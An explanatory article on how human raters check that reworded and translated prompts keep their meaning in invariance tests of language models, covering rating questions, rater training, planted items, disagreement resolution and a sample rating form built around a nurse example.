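# How human raters check that reworded and translated prompts keep their meaning

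## Why a reworded prompt needs a meaning check

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written prompt, and the same request can be worded in many ways. An invariance test compares the model's answer to one prompt, the source prompt, with its answers to variants, such as paraphrases or translations, that should have the same meaning. Researchers run these tests to find out whether a model responds to a prompt's meaning or to its wording. The comparison works only if the source prompt and the variant mean the same thing, so researchers commonly ask people to read the two side by side and check that they do.

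### The logic of the test

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020), the paper that introduced the CheckList method for testing language software, describes an invariance test, in which a tester changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the correct label, then checks that the model's prediction stays the same. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed for ordinary software in 1998. As Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable*, testers don't need to know the right answer, only how two answers should relate.

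Comparing a model's answers to two wordings of a question helps most where people dispute the right answer. For example, a model might answer yes to "A nurse looked at a colleague's medical record without asking. Was that wrong?" and no to "Without asking, a nurse looked at a co-worker's medical record. Was that wrong?" A tester can see a problem there without having a theory of medical privacy.

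Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the rule as a conditional: if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, then f(x₁) = f(x₂), where f(x) is the model's output for the input x. If the outputs differ, either the model is sensitive to wording or x₂ was never a paraphrase of x₁, in which case the difference is no evidence of a fault. The second possibility hardly arises in arithmetic. For example, x and −x must have the same square, and a computer turns x into −x exactly, whereas rewording a sentence can change its meaning.

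Suppose the variant had read "A nurse snooped in a colleague's medical record without permission. Was that wrong?" "Snooped" suggests a motive. "Without permission" settles something the source prompt leaves open, since a nurse may have standing authority to open the record and not have asked. A model that answers "it depends" to the source prompt and "yes" to this version has arguably read both correctly. An unintended difference in meaning like this is called meaning drift, and a source prompt and variant that differ in a respect the test must hold fixed form a defective pair. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier studies on the grounds that, unless the paraphrases have been rigorously validated, nobody can tell whether the inconsistency comes from the model or the paraphrases.

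Chance can also change an answer, because models usually choose their words partly at random, but researchers can correct for this statistically. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran each version of their ambiguous dilemmas 100 times and subtracted the variance that sampling alone would produce from the variance between paraphrases. For a verdict that the model gives at an average rate p, that sampling variance is p(1 − p)/100. The remaining variance combines wording sensitivity and meaning drift, and more runs will not separate them.

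Repeating a test may even make a defective prompt pair look more convincing than a real fault. Cho and colleagues applied 36 kinds of input change to three models in about 560,000 tests, then inspected 967 of the reported failures by hand. About 62% were real faults. The most common false alarm was a faulty change to the input, such as a simulated typing error that turned "capital" into "apitpul". When the researchers ran the failing tests ten times in all, 46% of the false alarms from faulty inputs recurred every time, compared with 21% of the real faults. This makes sense, since a difference in the input is present on every run.

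Conclusions about a model can depend heavily on the assumption that paraphrases keep a prompt's meaning. Libert and colleagues put nine models into three simulated jobs, one of them monitoring a chemical leak, and wrote each dilemma in five paraphrases. With the stakes held constant, the rate at which a model took a given action differed between paraphrases by as much as 99 percentage points. They conclude that alignment (getting an AI system to act on human values or intentions) cannot currently apply in any meaningful way to agents built on language models. They describe the paraphrases as holding every morally relevant feature constant, but report no human ratings of whether they do. Changes in meaning probably don't explain all of a 99-point difference. Still, the agent in the leak scenario needs a manager's approval to act, and a paraphrase that made this rule sound firmer could legitimately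 change a model's behavior substantially.

Human checking does not always settle whether a reworded prompt has kept its meaning. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) altered 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, then asked four models who was at fault. Small surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as often as the models changed their verdicts when asked the same thing again (4% to 13%, depending on the model). Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Two reviewers read 100 altered dilemmas and agreed that the core moral conflict had survived in every one.

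The 24.3% could be a weakness in the models or a reasonable response to the change of narrator. When "I" becomes "the main person", the account no longer comes from somebody with an interest in the verdict, and a sensible reader might trust it more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the narrator's perspective a cue that can change the social context a model infers. Both explanations remain open because the reviewers confirmed that the conflict was the same, but not whether it matters who describes it.

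An unchanged answer can also mislead. If a variant has drifted to "snooped" and the model answers "yes" to both versions, the tester records a pass, although the model may have missed a difference that a careful reader would act on. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports an example in which the meaning was changed deliberately. People's average moral rating of someone who pays off debts before "buying things for themselves" fell from 2.56 to −0.32 when the ending became "buying food for their children", while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.7 to 3.81.

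### Paraphrase, translation and back-translation

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as two pieces of language, from phrases to whole documents, that have the same meaning but possibly different words and structures. For example, "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" are paraphrases that share no words. A translation expresses the same meaning in another language. Back-translation puts the translated text back into the source language, often so that someone who reads only that language can compare the result with the original. It can also produce paraphrases, since the wording usually changes along the way. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) uses back-translation for this purpose, as one of three ways to reword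 106 test questions, along with swapping words and restructuring sentences.

Researchers have no agreed definition of how close two paraphrases must be. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) distinguish strict paraphrases, which must have exactly the same meaning, from the approximate ones that most linguists work with, which they call quasi-paraphrases. For quasi-paraphrases, they choose to ignore fine differences in the speaker's evaluation, in connotation and in how certain a statement sounds. For example, they accept "The school said that their buses seat 40 students each" and the same sentence with "cram in" in place of "seat", even though the two differ in whether they present the arrangement as a good one.

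"What Is a Paraphrase?" by Bhagat and Hovy lists 25 operations that produce quasi-paraphrases, which have only roughly the same meaning. One operation replaces an event with its possible future effect, so "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" may become "Google bought YouTube". When two annotators judged sentence pairs made by each operation, they accepted on average 95% of the synonym swaps and 70% of the swaps of event for effect. Swapping event for effect is useful for a search engine that wants to find every article about the deal, but the resulting pair would be defective in an invariance test that asks whether the deal has closed.

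By this approximate standard, "snooped in" is a fair paraphrase of "looked at", and a rater using the standard could approve it in good faith.

Context complicates both notions. Wahle notes that "club" and "nightclub" are interchangeable unless the club is a sports club. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" can describe the same animal, but a person who dislikes chihuahuas may still like dogs. "He kicked the bucket" means "he died" only as an idiom. "Can you pass the salt?" is phrased as a question but makes a request through implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without literally saying it. A colleague's "file" may well be the medical record on a hospital ward but something else in the personnel office. Raters who see a sentence without the rest of its prompt can get any of these wrong.

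### The same meaning for what purpose?

Bhagat and Hovy suggest that which paraphrases are useful depends on the application, and this seems right for invariance tests. Cho and colleagues give an illustration. Rewording "What's the tallest building?" as "What's the highest building?" doesn't harm a test of factual knowledge. Rewording "The movie was great" as "The movie was superb" is fine in ordinary conversation, but in a test where the model scores how positive a review is, the score may properly rise.

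Reworded mathematics problems are relatively easy to check because a list of rules can cover almost everything that affects the answer, and a computer can verify some of those rules. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports rewording such problems with a model instructed to keep all numbers and formulas, ask for the same final quantity, and add or drop no condition, entity or unit. A program then compared the numbers in the two versions and sent any mismatch back to be reworded again.

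What a reworded prompt must preserve depends on what the prompt is meant to test. For example, an arithmetic question might describe a nurse who looked at three records before lunch and four after, with the total as the answer. Changing "looked at" to "snooped in" leaves the answer at seven. If the question is whether the nurse did something wrong, the same change may decide the answer.

Each study's list of what a rewording must keep defines "same meaning" for that study, and the list differs again for instructions. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) reworded orders to simulated household agents and required only that the task and the intended object stay the same. The agents' success rates fell by 21% to 52%. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a longer list for a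 judgment about danger. Rewrites had to keep, among other things, who or what was at risk, the setting, the length of exposure and the order of the two options, and they could not introduce a new hazard or a moral rule.

### The usual procedure

Most studies generate prompt variants, screen them automatically, have people rate all of them or a sample, resolve the raters' disagreements, and then run the model under test on the remaining variants.

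Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write several paraphrases of each question and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The same model then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information. Finally, they ran an entailment check, in which a separate classifier estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The paraphrase and the original question each had to follow from the other. People rated about 1,250 pairs on whether both questions "ask the exact same thing", with agreement between 92% and 98% across the datasets.

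The researchers then put the questions to 13 models, with the randomness in the models' answers switched off. For up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the model's answer to the original wording (correct or not) differed from the majority verdict across the paraphrases. One defective paraphrase seldom changes a majority, so a few percent of defective pairs would have little effect on that figure. In up to 47% of the paraphrase sets, the model gave at least two conflicting results. Defective pairs could affect this figure more, because a single defective paraphrase is enough to create a conflict.

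Other studies rely less on human raters. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* started with 285 prompts and one rewrite of each by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other models compared each rewrite with its original, and 262 prompts passed. The authors then read 50 of the rewrites and found no change of meaning. A few of the others could still have changed the meaning, and authors are not impartial judges of their own work. The paper accordingly limits its claim to the rewrites tested, not rewording in general.

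When raters disagree, a study needs a way to settle the judgment. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports using at least three graduate students for each of 500 question pairs and taking a majority vote. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected human annotations of 4,452 paraphrases, with two annotators judging and a third person breaking ties. They later built their full test set with automatic filters, keeping the first candidate that passed and using the original sentence if none did. This fallback preserves meaning, but it makes some "variants" identical to their source prompts. Identical prompts cannot reveal sensitivity to wording, so the measured effect shrinks.

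Why ask people at all, when software can score the similarity of two sentences in a fraction of a second? Partly because somebody has to find out whether the software is right. Chataigner and colleagues tuned their filters against the human annotations and then counted how many of the paraphrases that passed were ones the annotators had also accepted. For rewrites into a formal style it was 93%. For changes between active and passive voice it was 43%, so most of what got through should not have. (The annotators were judging more than meaning here: a paraphrase also had to follow its instructions and sound natural.)

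A second language model used as a judge has a different weakness, which is that it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the variant. Faghih and colleagues used the same model as both writer and first judge. *Hallucination-R1* says it added human judges because several model judges may share biases.

A claim that two prompts mean the same is a claim about how competent readers understand them, and a similarity score can at best predict that. But readers differ. Even on synonym swaps, seemingly the simplest kind of rewording, Chataigner and colleagues' two main annotators agreed only a little more often than chance would predict. Across all kinds of rewording, most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural.

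## What raters are asked, and how they are trained and checked

How often raters approve a reworded prompt depends partly on the question they answer. In some studies, raters judge how similar two texts are; in others, they judge whether the rewording preserved the meaning, whether one text could replace the other, or whether both call for the same answer or task. A careful rater could approve "A nurse snooped in a colleague's medical record without permission" as a rewording of "A nurse looked at a colleague's medical record without asking" under some of these questions, but would have to reject it under others.

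### How similar are the texts?

The best-known similarity question comes from the Semantic Textual Similarity (STS) tasks, a series of competitions in which software tried to match human ratings of sentence pairs. The scale runs from 0 to 5:

| Score | Relation between the two sentences |
|---|---|
| 5 | Completely equivalent in meaning |
| 4 | Mostly equivalent, but unimportant details differ |
| 3 | Roughly equivalent, but important information differs or is missing |
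| 2 | Not equivalent, but some details are the same |
| 1 | Not equivalent, but on the same topic |
| 0 | Completely dissimilar |

Raters choose between 4 and 3 by judging whether a detail is important, and they have to decide for themselves what it might be important for. A rater who reads the two nurse sentences as reports of one event might give them a 4, while a rater thinking about whether the nurse did wrong might give them a 3.

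*PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024), a benchmark for software that detects paraphrases, gives good reason to doubt that an STS score of 4 is a reasonable pass mark for a paraphrase. A specialist in semantics and a student independently judged whether each of 338 STS pairs with scores between 4 and 5 was a paraphrase. In the final count, 109 pairs (32%) were. The two annotators initially disagreed on 56 pairs and could not settle 13 of them after discussion. They counted those 13 as non-paraphrases, on the grounds that it is easier to argue for a difference than to prove there is none. Accepting all 13 would have raised the share only to 36%.

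Both annotators rejected some pairs with a perfect score of 5 and accepted some with lower scores. STS pairs come largely from sources such as news reports and image captions, so near misses are probably more common among them than among variants that a model was asked to write. Still, if all 338 pairs had been kept as paraphrases, about two-thirds of them would have been bad.

### Did the rewording preserve the meaning?

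In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argue against asking raters about similarity. They studied two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that reword text to make a classifier mislabel it. Each starts with a text the classifier labels correctly, such as a positive film review, and swaps words for near-synonyms until the label changes. If the new text means the same as the old one, the changed label is a fault in the classifier. In one case, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

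Earlier studies often asked people to rate how similar two texts were. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, offered a ready-made form for this that ran from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because the sentences share most of their words, even if they mean different things. The objection seems right, but they did not try both questions on the same pairs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

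They instead asked raters to score their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They set the pass mark at an average of 4 ("agree"). For each combination of program and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier and collected ten ratings of each. TextFooler's rewordings averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70.

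Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to tighten TextFooler's limits. The program represents words and texts as lists of numbers and compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. The researchers asked people whether swapping one word for another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and raised the minimum similarity for words from 0.5 to 0.9 in light of the answers. For whole texts, they tried five limits between 0.95 and 0.99 and chose 0.98, where raters on average agreed that the meaning had survived. They also added a grammar checker. Under the new limits, the program's rewordings got better ratings and fooled the classifier far less often:

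| Texts | Mean rating, old limits | Mean rating, new limits | Classifier fooled, old limits | Classifier fooled, new limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The success rate of GeneticAttack's search method fell similarly on the single sentences, from 95% under TextFooler's old limits to 12% under the new ones. The grammar checker caused little of the drop, since switching it off raised TextFooler's success by about one percentage point at most. Removing the limit on word similarity brought success back to between 53% and 87%.

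Most of the apparent faults vanished once the limits on rewording were tightened to satisfy human readers. This doesn't mean that most of the original rewordings were defective, because tighter limits also exclude some good rewordings and leave the program fewer to try.

An average of 4 can also hide disagreement among raters. If seven raters strongly agree and three give scores of 1, 2 and 2, the average is exactly 4, although those three may have noticed a real problem. Such splits are likely, since on average only about five of the ten raters chose the same point on the scale. A set of pairs that averages 4.06 can also contain many pairs below 4.

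### Could one replace the other?

Raters asked about "meaning" must still decide what the meaning includes. One remedy is to ask whether the answer would stay the same. In a 2021 study of software that rewords questions, Tom Hosking and Mirella Lapata showed raters two rewordings of the same question and asked them to choose the one that better preserved the original meaning, without adding information, and was likely to have the same answer. *ReproHum #0744-02* (Steen and Markert, 2025) describes this protocol in detail and repeats the study.

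Asking raters whether two prompts have the same answer gives them something concrete to check, but different questions can share one. For example, the answer to both "How many legs does a spider have?" and "How many legs does a scorpion have?" is eight. The method also works better for factual questions than for contested ones. A rater who thinks the nurse did wrong in either case will say that the "looked at" and "snooped in" versions have the same answer, and approve the pair.

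Asking raters to choose between two rewordings creates a further problem for an invariance test, because the better one may still be defective. A choice was enough for Hosking and Lapata, who wanted to rank systems, but someone testing a model needs to know whether a particular variant is fit to use.

For instructions to a software agent, a tester can ask whether both versions require the same task. Kim and colleagues used a similar standard for their household agents. This standard would be too weak for the nurse example, where both versions ask the model to judge the nurse.

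*Hallucination-R1* asked raters whether a rewording of a factual question kept the "original querying intent and factual reference". They were to accept it only if it did not add, remove or change key entities, relations, conditions or the part of the question that determines the answer. The 500 pairs came from 100 questions, and 83% of the rewordings passed the majority vote. Three language models acting as judges accepted 84% to 87% across the full dataset. The similar totals are encouraging, but people and models may have rejected different pairs. The paper gives no figure for how often the raters agreed with one another.

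A rater following this instruction should reject "without permission" in the nurse variant, since permission is a condition. "Snooped" alone could pass, because it changes no entity, relation or condition. Letting such a word pass would rarely matter in a factual question.

The wording of the question can change the verdicts, at least when the rater is a language model. Michail and colleagues asked a small version of Llama 3 whether two sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content". With "paraphrases" in the question, the model wrongly accepted 9% of pairs that differed in meaning and wrongly rejected 12% of true paraphrases, averaged across datasets. With "semantically equivalent", it wrongly accepted 1% and wrongly rejected 41%. People may react less strongly, but a study should still print the exact question, and many don't. Arvan and Parde (2025),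 in *ReproHum*, cite a survey of 165 papers in which people had evaluated computer-generated text. The papers used more than 200 terms for quality, and about two-thirds did not define what they were measuring.

Sometimes "human validation" of paraphrases has nothing to do with equivalence. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, used GPT-4o to expand 1,194 scenarios into 4,941 requests for advice. Two trained annotators then checked 202 of the rewrites against four yes/no criteria:

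- whether the text contained elements relevant to the original scenario
- whether it suited the value it was supposed to express
- whether it repeated information
- whether a person could realistically face the situation

None of these asks whether the rewrite means the same as the original. For Rakshit and colleagues this was reasonable, since they wanted rewrites that kept the story but moved the emphasis to a different value, such as security or achievement. But they call the results paraphrases and report an average agreement of 0.597, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reader in a hurry could take the dataset for a set of equivalent prompts. (The average is puzzling in itself. They list scores of 0.603, 0.527 and −0.005 for three criteria and none for the fourth, and the plain mean of those three is 0.375.)

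### Choosing and briefing the raters

Crowd workers are the cheapest raters, and researchers usually select them by their record on past tasks. Morris and colleagues required more than 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate above 99%, and Hosking and Lapata set similar requirements. A good record suggests that a worker is diligent, but not necessarily that they notice small differences in meaning. Pay may also affect how carefully workers rate. Morris and colleagues paid 6 cents per rating, even when the pair consisted of full-length film reviews.

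*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests whether automatic descriptions of a model's internal features hold across languages, which required reliable paraphrases in English, Russian and Serbian. Karne used a more expensive method, recruiting native speakers through personal networks and paying them $125 to $200 for 200 pairs, or roughly 60 cents to a dollar per pair. Acquaintances may take more care than strangers, but they may also want the study to go well.

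Steen and Markert mention a newer concern, evidence that crowd workers increasingly use language models. A researcher who pays for a human opinion may receive a model's output instead.

Some prompts need raters who know the subject. Hospital rules determine whether a nurse may open a record without asking, and raters who have never worked in a hospital may read "without asking" and "without permission" as synonyms. A study of medical prompts should probably include at least a few raters with medical experience.

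Written guidelines tell raters which differences count. Karne's raters answered two separate yes/no questions, one about meaning and one about whether the paraphrase read naturally. The answer on meaning was yes if both sentences made the same factual claim. Raters were to ignore wording, word order and style, and to answer no if they found any of the following:

- a flipped negation
- a changed number
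- a changed or missing name of a person, place, organization or date
- a change of tense that affects the meaning
- a change of modality, such as "may" becoming "will"
- a reversed comparison, or a subject and object that have changed places
- any other addition, omission or weakening that alters the claim

Karne also gave worked examples based on the sentence "The committee voted to approve the budget on Tuesday". The rewording "On Tuesday, the committee approved the budget by vote" gets a yes for both meaning and naturalness. A version in which the committee rejects the budget fails on meaning, even though it reads naturally. "On Tuesday, committee voted approval to budget" keeps the meaning but sounds unnatural.

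These examples are all fairly easy. Raters need more help with borderline pairs, so guidelines should include several, each with a decision and a reason. In the nurse example, "co-worker" is arguably a little broader than "colleague", since it might cover a porter or a cook. That difference seems irrelevant to whether the nurse did wrong, so the guidelines can list it as one to ignore. "Checked a colleague's medical record" is harder, because "checked" suggests that the nurse had a reason to look. The "factual claim" standard also needs changing for prompts like this. It fits Karne's sentences, which come from news, educational and travel texts, but "looked at" and "snooped in" could describe the same facts and still differ in meaning.

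A pilot shows where the guidelines are unclear. A few raters might each judge 30 pairs, compare their reasons, and point out instructions they had read differently. The researcher then revises the instructions and leaves the pilot pairs out of the final results, because the raters have already discussed them. Michail and colleagues discussed their disagreements after rating all 338 pairs. Having some of that discussion during a pilot can improve the remaining ratings.

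### Planting pairs with known answers

A planted item is a pair whose correct rating the researcher knows in advance. Other names include distractor, attention check and, in Wahle's thesis, gold question. Hosking and Lapata added two planted items to every batch of 30 comparisons. In one, raters saw a known paraphrase of the original question beside a paraphrase of a completely different question, and had to pick the known paraphrase as closer in meaning. In the other, they saw a known paraphrase beside an exact copy of the original, and had to pick the paraphrase as more different. If a rater failed either item, the researchers rejected the batch and had it done again.

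Such items catch people who click at random, but not people who read too quickly to notice that "without permission" has replaced "without asking". When Steen and Markert repeated the study, they included two items about meaning in each batch, about 240 in all, and raters missed one. Half of the raters finished in under 7 minutes and 16 seconds, which is about 14 seconds for each comparison of three questions. They were evidently paying some attention, but these results don't show whether they would have noticed a subtle change of meaning.

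Morris and colleagues used no planted items but recommended that future studies include easy ones and reject the work of raters who do badly on them. An invariance test would also benefit from some difficult ones, such as the snooping nurse. Some planted pairs should be good paraphrases, or a rater could get full marks by rejecting everything.

Researchers can also use difficult planted items to estimate how often raters miss real changes in meaning. If raters catch 14 of 20 planted changes in how serious an act sounds, they probably miss about 30% of equally subtle real changes. The figure is rough because it comes from only 20 items, and it applies only if the planted changes resemble the real ones.

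A researcher should check the platform's rules before relying on planted items to reject work. Steen and Markert found their raters on Prolific, which did not allow them to reject a submission for missing such items. They removed the original warning about attention checks from the instructions and kept the batch with the missed item.

### Keeping the ratings independent

Each rater should work alone until all the ratings are in. If two raters discuss a pair before rating it, their ratings are not independent, and their agreement can't be used to judge how clear the pair is.

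Raters also shouldn't know how the model answered or what result the researcher hopes for. A rater who learns that the model changed its verdict may look for a difference in meaning that would justify the change. If the researcher hopes to show that models are fragile, a rater who knows this and wants to help may approve doubtful pairs. In *Hallucination-R1*, raters saw only the original question and the rewording.

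The design of the task can encourage approval even if nobody tells raters what result is hoped for. In Karne's English set, 96% of paraphrases needed no correction, so a rater would soon learn that yes is nearly always right. Rejecting a paraphrase also took more work, because the rater had to write a better one. This rule is useful because a correction shows exactly what the rater objected to, and it meant Karne didn't have to discard any sentences. Including some deliberately defective pairs would reduce the temptation to approve everything.

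Randomizing the order of the pairs spreads the effects of practice and tiredness across the set. Morris and colleagues also randomized the order of the two texts within each pair and highlighted the characters that differed. Highlighting helps raters find one changed word in a long review. Random placement stops raters from treating the text on the left as the standard, but then they can't tell which text is the original. Raters therefore have to be asked whether either text contains something the other doesn't, rather than whether the variant "adds" something.

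### When raters disagree

A majority vote is the simplest way to settle disagreements. It works well if they are mostly slips, but less well if one rater has noticed a real difference that the others missed. Suppose three people rate each pair independently, and each has a 40% chance of spotting a subtle change. At least two will spot it only 35% of the time, whereas at least one will spot it 78% of the time. But acting on a single objection also removes more good pairs. If each rater wrongly objects to 5% of good pairs, a majority will reject fewer than 1% of them, while at least one rater will object to 14%.

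A sensible compromise is to have someone recheck every pair that a rater objected to, after reading the rater's reason. Michail and colleagues did something similar by discussing their disagreements and rejecting the pairs they couldn't settle. In a discussion, though, the more senior or stubborn person may win regardless of the evidence. Researchers should keep the original ratings so that readers can see how much the discussion changed.

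Karne settled disagreements between raters by rules fixed in advance, not by discussion. Two people judged 100 of the 300 paraphrases in each language, and one person judged each of the rest. If only one of the two objected, Karne adopted that person's correction. If both objected and offered different corrections, the choice depended on whether the sentence's number in the source collection was odd or even. That number is unrelated to the quality of the corrections, so Karne could not favor the more convenient one.

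Karne's figures also show the value of a second reader. In Serbian, 37 of the 100 paraphrases that two people judged were corrected, compared with 51 of the 200 (about 26%) that one person judged. In Russian, the figures were 13% and 7.5%. Some of the extra corrections concerned naturalness rather than meaning, and some may have been unnecessary. But the paraphrases with only one reader probably still contain a fair number of problems that a second reader would have found. The two English raters agreed on all 100 of their shared pairs, but this is weak evidence that they would catch the same problems, because they approved 99 of the pairs.

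### Would other raters reach the same result?

ReproHum, a project that repeats human evaluations in language research, arranged for two teams to rerun the Hosking and Lapata study: Steen and Markert at Heidelberg University, and Arvan and Parde at the University of Illinois Chicago. The original study compared four systems on 200 questions, with three raters for each of 1,200 comparisons. Both teams reused the original comparisons and adapted the original rating screen. They asked raters only about meaning, not fluency or difference in wording, and recruited them through Prolific instead of Mechanical Turk.

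The scores below run from −100, for a system that lost every comparison, to 100, for one that won them all. Separator is Hosking and Lapata's own system, and VAE is a simpler version of it.

| System | Original | Heidelberg | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 58 | 57 | 57 |
| Separator | −6 | −3 | 1 |
| Latent BoW | −12 | −9 | −13 |
| DiPS | −39 | −46 | −45 |

The ranking was the same each time. In Steen and Markert's Heidelberg study, raters agreed on 81.3% of judgments. Arvan and Parde, in Chicago, measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, and reported 0.539, conventionally called moderate. In arguing for their system, Separator, Hosking and Lapata had claimed that it preserves meaning better than Latent BoW. Arvan and Parde found a statistically significant difference between the two systems in meaning preservation, but Steen and Markert did not. In Steen and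 Markert's study, Separator won only 53% of direct comparisons.

The other comparisons were easier. Steen and Markert found that 46% of VAE's paraphrases were exact copies of the original question, which preserve its meaning perfectly. DiPS often replaced words outside its vocabulary with a placeholder. To show how much these cues helped the raters, Steen and Markert tried a rule that requires no understanding of the text. The rule picks an exact copy if there is one, otherwise avoids the output with a placeholder, and otherwise chooses at random. It roughly reproduced VAE's high score and DiPS's low one.

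The ratings were repeatable, but largely because many of the choices were obvious. An invariance test depends on closer choices, more like those between Separator and Latent BoW, where the two teams reached different conclusions. Hosking and Lapata also supplied materials they had never published, which most researchers don't have access to. Arvan and Parde cite a review of 177 papers with human evaluations, of which only about 13% offered enough accessible information for someone else to repeat the work with confidence.

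### A rating form for the nurse example

This form is for a test of whether a model's moral verdict depends on wording. Each rater completes it alone, sees the two texts in random order, and doesn't see the model's answers.

> **Text A:** A nurse looked at a colleague's medical record without asking. Was that wrong?
>
> **Text B:** A nurse snooped in a colleague's medical record without permission. Was that wrong?
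>
> Ignore differences in word order, grammar and style unless they affect an answer.
>
> 1. Do both texts describe the same people and the same basic act? *Yes / No / Can't tell*
> 2. Does either text mention or suggest a fact, condition or motive that the other leaves open? *Only A / Only B / Both / Neither / Can't tell.* If so, copy the words.
> 3. Does the act sound worse in one text? *Worse in A / Worse in B / No difference / Can't tell*
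> 4. Do both texts call for the same kind of answer? *Yes / No / Can't tell*
> 5. Could a careful person reasonably answer the two texts' questions differently, even if you would not? *Yes / No / Can't tell*
> 6. Could either text replace the other in this test? *Yes / No / Unsure.* If you answered No or Unsure, copy the words that led to your answer.
> 7. Does each text read naturally? *Both / Only A / Only B / Neither.* This does not affect your answer to question 6.

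For this pair, a careful rater would probably answer yes to questions 1 and 4. For questions 2 and 3, the rater would probably choose B and copy "snooped" and "without permission". The answer to question 5 should be yes, because a nurse who didn't ask may still have been entitled to look, which makes the answer to question 6 no. If Text B were "Without asking, a nurse looked at a co-worker's medical record. Was that wrong?", the rater should find nothing to copy and accept the pair. A researcher could plant both versions among the other pairs, far enough apart that raters don't compare them.

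## How automatic rewording changes meaning

Raters find more problems when they know what to look for, and the likely problems depend on the kind of rewording. Chataigner and colleagues, who call their method AUGMENT, give the most detailed breakdown of problems by kind of rewording.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 reworded passages from BBQ, a set of questions that tests models for social stereotypes, in five ways. They changed prepositions, replaced verbs and adjectives with synonyms, switched between active and passive voice, made the text formal, or put it into African American English (AAE). Each model could offer up to five versions per passage. Annotators called a paraphrase valid only if it followed the instruction, sounded natural and kept the meaning. The table covers all 4,452 paraphrases. Its last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures two annotators' agreement beyond chance.

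| Rewording | Model | Valid | Broke the instruction | Unnatural | Changed the meaning | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | GPT-4o | 82% | 9% | 7% | 2% | 0.76 |
| Prepositions | DeepSeek | 65% | 28% | 5% | 2% | 0.92 |
| Synonyms | GPT-4o | 77% | 0% | 13% | 9% | 0.23 |
| Synonyms | DeepSeek | 62% | 0% | 18% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Active/passive | GPT-4o | 33% | 38% | 8% | 21% | 0.51 |
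| Active/passive | DeepSeek | 39% | 41% | 10% | 11% | 0.33 |
| Formal style | GPT-4o | 92% | 6% | 0% | 2% | 0.79 |
| Formal style | DeepSeek | 89% | 6% | 1% | 4% | 0.75 |
| AAE | GPT-4o | 72% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0.45 |
| AAE | DeepSeek | 76% | 23% | 0% | 1% | 0.59 |

Chataigner and colleagues report each type of error as a share of the invalid paraphrases. The table converts these to shares of all paraphrases, because it is easy to mistake the failure rate for the rate of changes in meaning. Annotators rejected two-thirds of GPT-4o's active/passive paraphrases, but they rejected only 21% of the full set for changing the meaning. Among the paraphrases meant to be more formal, they rejected a change from "experienced a difficult break-up" to "gone through a difficult break-up" because the new wording means the same thing but is no more formal.

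The figures in the meaning column may be too low, however. The error shares add up to 100%, so annotators apparently gave only one reason per rejection. If a paraphrase both broke the instruction and changed the meaning, they may have recorded only the broken instruction.

An older experiment also found that paraphrases often failed the instruction without changing the meaning. Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 for 500 paraphrases, each using one of ten specified changes. Success ranged from 82% for reordering words to 34% for the hardest type. The model made a different change from the one requested in about 60% of the failures, and only 17% of failures altered the meaning.

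### Synonyms and prepositions

Replacing a word with a similar one can keep a sentence's meaning, as when "Google bought YouTube" becomes "Google acquired YouTube", but it can also change it. In AUGMENT, a model changed "missed a lot of work lately" to "avoided a lot of work lately". People can miss work because they are ill, but avoiding it is a choice. One annotator objected to the change and the other accepted it.

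Some synonyms fail because the original word has a technical sense. An econometrics question in AUGMENT describes a test of 100 firms in which three fund managers "significantly" beat the market, and asks whether this is evidence that the market is inefficient. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about five in 100 would pass by luck, so three is no evidence of inefficiency. The rewording replaces "significantly" with "notably", which removes the clue that the question is about statistical significance.

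Some words are synonyms only in context. Meier and colleagues illustrate same-meaning substitution with a news sentence in which "offering the cargo for sale" becomes "offering the explosives for sale". The meaning stays the same for a reader who already knows the ship was carrying explosives. But in a prompt that asks whether the sale was legal, the second version adds a decisive fact.

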